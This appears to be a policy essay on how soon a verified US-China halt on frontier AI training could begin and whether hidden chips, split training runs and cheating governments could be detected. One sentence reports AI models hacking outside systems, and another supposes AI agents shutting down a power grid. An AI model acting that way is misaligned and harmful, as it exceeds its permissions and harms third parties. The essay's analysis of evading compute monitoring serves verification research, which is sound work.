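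A halt that each side wants to verify on the other's territory is more like the INF Treaty, for which much of the preparation came before the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union first accepted foreign inspections of its military exercises in 1986. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, five months before the treaty entered into force, and the two governments had already exchanged lists of their missiles and sites. Inspectors could therefore check the declared sites in July and August.

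Building a new inspectorate can take years. Signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent four years setting one up in The Hague, and the convention could not take effect until at least two years after signature. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, but the agency's board approved the standard inspection agreement only in 1971, a year after the treaty took effect.

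The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to bring its large chip clusters into monitored facilities, so effective monitoring would begin some months after ratification. American ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate approved the test ban seven weeks after it was signed and the INF Treaty within six months, but took more than four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor can abandon one more easily than a treaty.

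Governments can pause an activity much sooner if they don't insist on verifying compliance. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests at the end of October if the Soviet Union did the same, and by early November both countries had stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, within days of announcing that it would. A similar AI moratorium could begin in about three months, but either side could end it just as abruptly, or cheat without anyone noticing.

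Based on this record, once both governments want a halt, reaching an agreement (*A*) and putting it into force (*F*) would together take perhaps three months for an unverified moratorium and one to two years for a verified treaty. How long it will take both governments to want a halt is unknown.

### The rules that bind AI companies now

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in that group. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. It can now evaluate these models, demand safety measures, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or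 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can't simply order a company to stop training, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If an American company kept its best model for its own researchers, the Commission might never gain authority over that model. The threat of losing European customers could still make a company more careful, but it would have the least effect on a company that expected internal use to matter more than sales.

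In the United States, the binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, only about a year after it was introduced. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar reporting rules and puts oversight in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both are mainly disclosure laws, and neither lets an official stop a training run on the grounds that the resulting model would be too capable.

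In September, the lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois wrote that AI progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let outsiders verify it, but they did not want this to replace legislation.

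### The voluntary accord

The federal government's main response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is about frontier AI as a whole, not only systems far more capable than people.

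*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control described in the accord. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says governments might eventually turn these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

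None of these four layers limits how capable a model may become. They could help a later halt, because outside auditors would learn how to inspect frontier companies. But a company can stop cooperating when an audit threatens to delay its next model. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

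### What became of the US-China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). The two governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

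The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It is meant to let either country flag incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*), but it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

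Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected more from the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he planned for the dialogue there to include sharing methods of testing models.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether their officials held the promised exchange. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a dialogue session nor an agreement on AI. It reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control.

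Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both supported reasonable safety rules (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026). He said they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

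This is still some progress, since Trump wanted to leave AI alone in September and publicly favored some shared rules in November. But the two countries have not finished the first of the six stages that Scher and colleagues propose, and the treaty comes in the fourth.

The calls at the United Nations have no legal force either. In the week of September 21, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing," according to Aguirre. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them.

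### How the United States could order a halt

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make its companies slow down with almost no preparation. A reader of its blog replied that no law permits this, and that a new one would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Both have a point, because the government could easily find and visit the few companies concerned, but its existing legal powers are poorly suited to forcing a slowdown.

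Among existing statutes, export-control law is the quickest to use, because the Commerce Department can issue rules without the usual period of public comment. The government used it in June to ban two of Anthropic's models. The law covers transfers to foreigners, including foreign employees working in the United States, so it could disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, but it could not stop the company's American staff from training a new model on American chips.

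The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industrial resources toward national defense. In 2023, the Biden administration issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could restore the reporting requirement, but the act exists to make factories produce more for defense, and one reader thought courts would resist its use to make data centers produce less.

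The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during an emergency that comes mainly from abroad. A president could use it to cut off Chinese customers from American data centers, but it hardly applies to an American company that trains a model in the United States with its own money. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), ruling 6–3 that it does not authorize tariffs.

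A president could order a stop without clear legal authority, but two precedents show that whether it held would depend heavily on Congress. In March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a wartime law that arguably did not apply. Congress approved the closure three days later, and banks began reopening the following week once officials judged them sound. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills without clear authority from Congress, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

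An emergency order could halt training at the large companies for some weeks, perhaps long enough for Congress to act. It could not provide trained inspectors or standards for deciding when training may resume. A president would also have to believe in the danger to issue the order, and Trump has called the warnings a hoax.

**New legislation.** Congress could ban training above a limit, require licenses, and pay for inspectors. The reader's estimate of four to six years includes passing the law, setting up an agency, and one to two years of rulemaking. Past crises suggest a somewhat shorter time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting became law eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, and the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation became law 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. At those speeds, counting from January 2027, a law would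 pass between September 2027 and November 2028, and detailed rules would follow one or two years later.

A simple ban takes less time to put in place than a licensing system, because Congress can write it into the statute and have it take effect on signature. Emergency bills have passed within days. A crude halt can therefore take effect sooner than the careful pacing that many companies would prefer.

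The midterm elections improved the prospects for some legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

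Trump's position therefore still matters a great deal. News Made Clear reports that he would not veto reasonable safeguards but objects to measures that he thinks would destroy trillions of dollars in value. He could plausibly accept rules on testing and disclosure, and perhaps parts of the law Amodei proposes. He would almost certainly object to a halt, since about a third of American wealth is in stocks that depend on AI. His term runs until January 2029, and in most of the forecasts AI has automated AI research by then.

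### Would a shock speed everything up?

Many people expect governments to act once AI causes a frightening enough accident, and countries have sometimes made international law very quickly after a shock. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within eight months and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within ten. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalize the financing of terrorism. If its permanent members agreed, the Council could prohibit large training runs just as quickly.

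These cases are less encouraging given what was already in place. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis helped them finish work already under way. The Security Council's order needed no foreign inspectors, and it mostly required governments to pursue people they already regarded as enemies. A halt would require the two most powerful governments to restrain their own leading companies.

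The response to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 may be the best comparison. Governments adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October, six months after the explosion. A convention on reactor safety took effect only in October 1996. Telling neighboring countries about an accident is a small burden on a government, whereas safety obligations affect how it runs an industry.

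The response to the events of summer 2026 has followed the same pattern so far. Within about three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel and six companies had signed the accord. The table compares what was in place in early December with what a verified halt would need.

| What a halt needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| A legal limit on training | None in EU or US federal law |
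| Agreement between the United States and China | Talks, and an incident channel with no published rules for its use |
| Independent inspectors | Auditors that six companies have promised to use |
| Penalties | Fines under EU and state laws, but none for training too capable a model |

The summer's incidents are a weak test because they did little damage and killed nobody. A disaster with thousands of victims would put far more pressure on governments, and Trump could find it hard to keep resisting. But a large shock could also make countries trust each other less. If AI agents shut down a power grid, for example, the government affected might first suspect a foreign attack and speed up its own military AI. A working incident channel would make that mistake less likely, which is a good reason to agree on its rules before a crisis.

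A government can also do more in the weeks after a disaster if it has prepared. One of the blog's readers recommended drafting a bill now so that Congress could adopt it after the next incident. Governments can also draft a treaty, list large data centers and train inspectors in advance, without committing to a halt.

Even if a disaster in mid-2027 persuaded both governments at once, a verified halt at the pace of the INF Treaty would not begin until autumn 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast when it shortened its timelines in November, only an emergency order or an unverified moratorium could take effect soon enough.

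## Whether a hidden violation could be found

The United States and China could begin an unverified moratorium within months, but each would have to trust that the other had stopped. A verified halt removes that problem only if inspectors can catch a government trying to deceive them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reduces the task to keeping control of AI chips. Inspectors must monitor every site with enough chips to break the agreement. They have to make sure that nobody misuses the chips at monitored sites, that new chips go to such sites, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden.

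Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. That would weaken the whole agreement, because a violator will choose the way of cheating least likely to be noticed. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of attempts to misuse a monitored data center but only 40 percent of attempts to use a hidden one. The chance of catching a well-informed violator is then roughly 40 percent, by the reasoning in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

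### Watching declared chips

The surest way to stop someone from misusing a chip is to switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can do this because the chips would sit in known buildings, where an operator can cut the power from a single point. But a halt would leave existing AI systems running, so most chips would stay on. Inspectors would have to tell whether a busy chip was running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

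AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors can find a hidden violation without new technology. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could look first at the jobs that use the most computation, and question the staff who run them. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

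The usual objection is that inspectors would steal trade secrets, but according to the article, governments can steal them anyway by hacking or recruiting employees. This is a fair answer for research ideas, which already spread when staff change jobs. It is less convincing for military work in the same data centers, because neither government would want the other to see that work.

Engineers have therefore proposed less intrusive checks. Inspectors could re-run random pieces of a declared job on chips they trust and compare the results. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it could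 not efficiently join a larger training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a declared cluster.

Electricity meters are cheaper, but on their own they are not enough to rule out hidden computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested them on Nvidia's older A100 chips, assuming an operator who tries to fool the meter. The operator could hide computation equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions the paper considered, which can include re-running the declared work, the share that inspectors could not rule out fell to 5.9 percent.

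Even 5.9 percent is a lot under a strict treaty. In a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would equal the work of 5,900 chips. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 5,900 of them would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. The result may not hold exactly for newer chips, but it is a good reason to use meters only alongside inspectors and other checks.

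### What inspectors could use today

Most of the technical tools still need years of work. The table combines estimates from Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

| Tool | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and a chip registry | Confirm that declared chips stay where they are | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies | Reveal violations of any kind | Usable now, but reliability is unclear |
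| Limits on connections between chips | Keep small groups of chips out of large training runs | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Power sensors and network recorders | Check that declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Report the chip's location or use | 1 to 2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |
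| Counters built into new chips | Measure computation directly | 18 months to 4 years to develop, 4 more to spread widely |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Built-in counters would take five and a half to eight years in total, longer than the time left in the forecasts from November. Even the attached processors would take two to three years. A halt that began in 2027 or 2028 would therefore depend mainly on people to detect violations.

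Security is the main reason for the delay. A government that owns a chip can take it apart in private and look for ways to make it report falsely. Baker and colleagues describe chip security's poor record even against much weaker attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the protections of an Intel security component with a high security certification. Engineers usually cannot repair such faults once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

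Ansari thinks a treaty can work without perfect security. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Large AI projects need many people, which gives inspectors more potential human sources. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer or government could not easily silence a whistleblower. But a state could limit a secret project to a small, carefully chosen group, and it would need fewer people as AI systems took over more of the research.

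### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. The chips depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories, a packaging step that TSMC also dominates, and memory from only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips.

Inspectors could therefore follow each chip to a monitored data center, as the draft treaty proposes, and governments could stop supplies to any factory that refused to admit the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A thief might still take a few chips in transit, but not enough for a large project.

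This would also make the search for hidden chips much easier. If no new chips could go missing, inspectors would only have to find those already missing when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centers, though they would do both.

The advantage may not last. Ansari warns that chipmaking is likely to become less concentrated in about the time engineers need to develop the missing tools. A new Chinese supply chain would be only a small obstacle if China joined the treaty and let inspectors into its factories, but if it stayed out, it could supply chips that nobody outside the country had counted.

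### Finding chips that are already hidden

Nobody kept a register of who bought AI chips, so inspectors would have to compile one. In the best public attempt, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

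Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of these, which might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough and very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since a million chips would be enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 each. Investigators could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located the data centers that house about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites. Governments should be able to locate a much larger share, because they could demand sales records that Epoch AI never saw.

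Satellites can find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but a data center of this capacity normally has large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

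Smaller sites look more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-meter shipping container. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. Many other businesses use as much power as a small data center, so inspectors could not identify one by its electricity use alone.

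*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of this work, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government could disguise a data center or give it a separate power supply, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection. A site at the top of that range could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months. But Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a large site takes extra contractors and staff, each of whom could become a source for a foreign intelligence service.

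Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public satellite images, that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that their range for deliberate concealment is very uncertain. They also say they leave out consumer chips, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Detection may be easier than their analysis suggests if agencies can find smaller sites, but most of the other limitations make it look easier than it may be.

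### How many chips a violation takes

How much a missed site matters depends on what its owner could do with it. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. An owner with 16 chips, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about five years, or about two with faster, less precise arithmetic.

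Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft by Scher and colleagues with three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table adds how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, and how many chips would reach it in two years.

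| Proposal | Strict limit on a training run | Time on 10,000 hidden chips | Chips needed to reach it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | About 40 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | About 400 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | About 40,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | About 40,000 |

Only the 10²⁷ FLOP limit is high enough that breaking it within two years would require a site that satellites can usually find. That makes it much easier to enforce, but it would have allowed a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. Miotti and Aguirre would therefore also require licenses for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and for large clusters, which Miotti sets at above roughly 100 H100s and Aguirre at above roughly 1,000. Inspectors would have the same difficulty finding unlicensed clusters of those sizes as finding sites that could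 break the lower limits.

A violation of the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, would be hard to detect but would not be dangerous in itself, since developers have already trained dozens of models above it. The low limit leaves a margin for error. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a developer who secretly used ten times the permitted computation would still be a factor of 100 short. Inspectors could therefore miss some small violations, as long as they found any project large enough to train a dangerous model.

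### Many small sites

A violator could try to avoid detection by splitting a large training run among many small sites. Ordinary training needs all the chips in one place because they exchange updates constantly. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models such runs with sites no larger than the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. Rahman works at the same institute as the people who drafted the treaty.

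The results show a gap in the draft, because a well-funded developer could pass 10²⁴ FLOP with a few million dollars' worth of hardware without owning a cluster large enough to register. Larger runs are much less practical. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the model would be only about as good as one trained in a normal data center with a fifth of the computation. The penalty is large partly because each small site has too little memory to hold a large model. Rahman therefore wants owners to register clusters according to their memory as well as their speed, and recommends chip tracking, financial investigations and protection for whistleblowers.

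Utilities could also help with the search. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American households. Its power use hardly varies between day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing. In a sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent had such a steady load. If a small site had its own meter, the utility could probably identify it.

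British Columbia's utility, BC Hydro, once searched its grid for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and it reduced annual theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts. An AI developer who paid the bills would be harder to find, because there would be no gap between the power the utility supplied and the power it sold.

A small site could also share a meter with a larger business that masks its consumption. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster in this way, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. Let *f* be the share of these sites that they visit and *k* the number of hidden clusters. The chance that they miss every cluster is:

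(1 − *f*)^*k*

Random inspections work best against the largest training runs, which are the violations that matter most, because those runs need more clusters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 130 clusters. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would need to visit only 2.3 percent of the possible sites, or about 2,700 a year for two years. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 13 clusters, inspectors would need to make roughly 24,000 visits a year. By the same formula, finding at least one of the two clusters needed to pass 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 90,000 a year.

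These numbers depend on the assumptions that each visit to a guilty site succeeds, the violator uses the public grid, and inspectors can trust the electricity data. The method could help the United States police private companies at home but would be much less useful against a foreign government that controls its own grid and can alter the records.

A 95 percent chance of detection may not be enough to deter a violator who expects a great deal from superintelligence. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections. If *G* is what the violator would gain by succeeding and *P* the penalty if caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below:

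*G* ÷ (*G* + *P*)

If the gain is 19 times as large as the penalty, this comes to 95 percent. Persuading governments that nobody could control a superintelligence would reduce *G*, and so the amount of inspection a treaty needs.

### Why the search gets harder

As methods improve, a project needs less computation, so inspectors must find smaller and smaller projects. Parshall still estimates that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. Under a treaty like the draft, Parshall follows Rahman in assuming that it would fall 1.5-fold a year. The lower figure is a guess about how well restrictions on research would work, since nobody has tried them.

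If the margin between the legal limit and a dangerous model is a factor of *M*, and the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the margin lasts for this many years:

ln *M* ÷ ln *g*

The table applies this to a thousandfold margin, such as the one between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. It also shows when a project that needs 40,000 chips today would need only 10,000, which is about the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

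| Annual fall in computation needed | A thousandfold margin lasts | 40,000 chips become 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 27-fold | 2.1 years | 5 months |

The last row shows the risk from automated research. Cotra calculated that better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to explain the doubling of Anthropic's overall progress. If that meant three years' worth of the usual savings every year, the computation needed would fall 27-fold annually. A halt should prevent this if it stopped companies from using AI to research better methods, but it might not if it restricted only training runs.

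Slower progress also helps both inspectors and violators by making longer training runs worthwhile. When methods are improving quickly, a very long run makes little sense because a rival who starts later with better methods and chips will finish first. Parshall calculates that the longest worthwhile run lasts about four and a half months at today's pace and about two years under a treaty. A longer run would give inspectors more time to find a secret project, but the project could also use fewer chips.

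Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely, because chips are becoming faster and more plentiful. They would use verification to give people time to understand new capabilities and build defenses before those capabilities spread. Governments that needed longer could restrict chip production and perhaps the research that uses the most computing power. Scher and colleagues think a halt may need to last decades, in which case such restrictions would matter at least as much as data center inspections.

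Restrictions on research are hard to verify because a small team leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some aimed at secret projects and others at known organizations or declared chips. Scher and colleagues would rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, which work best while AI research still needs large teams of people.

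## Whether a halt would hold close to the threshold

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a halt and inspectors are at work. The others can stop a government that decides to cheat only if they act within its breakout time, the time it needs to reach the forbidden capability:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time depends on how much computation the violator still needs and how many chips it has. Suppose it needs another 10²⁶ FLOP to cross the capability threshold, and each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of these chips would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and take about 290 days.

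| Hidden chips | Breakout time | After a threefold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |

If intelligence agencies take 60 days to notice a site, and governments take another 60 to confirm the violation and shut it down, governments stop the smaller site with more than five months to spare. After the gain in efficiency, they are 24 days too late to stop it. They are too late for the larger site with or without that gain, unless agencies discover it before training begins.

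Nobody knows how many chips a violator could hide. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If a single project controlled all of them, its breakout time would be 290 days with 10,000 chips and 6 days with 500,000. According to a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before a deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without leaving clear evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of today's roughly 20 million frontier chips.

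Growth in computing also shortens the breakout time, even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries, but these help less as it catches up. If it started a secret project on the first day of the halt, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Because computing capacity doubles every six months during the halt, a project that starts a year in needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to find a project would therefore find one started on the first day in time, but not one started a year later.

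Gan's figures describe a scenario, not real countries, and they give the time to catch up with a rival, not to cross the capability threshold. The figures also depend on how similar the countries are. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start.

### Whether cheating would pay

A government might keep an agreement it could break, if breaking it looked like a bad bet. Let *d* be the chance that the others catch the violator in time and *r* the chance, in the violator's own opinion, that superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Let *V* be the value of success, *L* the loss from catastrophe and *P* the penalty for a failed attempt. The expected gain from cheating is:

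(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *r*)*V* − *rL*] − *dP*

The table shows how the probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends on *r*, using invented values of 100 for success, 1,000 for the loss and 50 for the penalty.

| Violator's estimate of the risk of catastrophe | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 8% | 19% |
| 10% | None |

If inspectors would catch 40 percent of violators, a leader who puts the risk at 5 percent gains by cheating, but one who puts it at 10 percent would not cheat even without inspectors. Convincing governments of the danger therefore helps prevent cheating, and may be easier than raising the chance of detection.

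Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that leaders would keep a treaty to save their own lives if they understood the danger. They say people who expect countries to defect are imagining a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies, whereas they think building superintelligence with present methods would be suicide. But governments would have to be convinced of this and stay convinced through changes of leadership and years in which nothing terrible happened.

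Even a frightened leader might cheat if a rival seemed likely to. Scher and colleagues recognize that leaders may weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In the example, suppose a leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and rates the harm of losing to a rival who keeps control at 100. Cheating then becomes the better choice if the leader thinks the rival has more than about a 23 percent chance of secretly succeeding. Inspections therefore have to reassure honest governments as well as catch dishonest ones, and reassurance may be harder because no inspector can prove that a hidden site does not exist.

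Gan considers a penalty in which the other country responds to a secret advance by restarting its own program. With the payoffs in Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make compliance as attractive as cheating. That required chance is low, and at that level a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Monitoring also has to cost each country less than the country gains from the agreement. As the breakout time shrinks, inspectors must work faster, which raises the cost. In the example, both countries are willing to pay until the nineteenth month of a planned 36-month halt. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more to them and could last about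 25 months.

Threatening to race would not deter the follower at first if the danger is much higher. When Gan assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know this. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable. Fear of superintelligence makes cheating less tempting, but it also makes the threat less credible. Governments that take the danger seriously would need ways to stop a violator's project without starting one of their own.

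### Sanctions, sabotage and force

In a post about countries that stay outside the draft treaty, MIRI describes how members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt an economy. They add to the penalty a government expects for cheating, but they would hardly have begun by the end of a 29-day breakout.

Refusing to sell chips works earlier, before a country has enough of them to cheat, but some chips still get through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which suggests large-scale smuggling, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference of about $3 billion would pay for about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, as many as the larger hidden site in the example has. Export controls still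 matter because a country that can't import chips has to make its own, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

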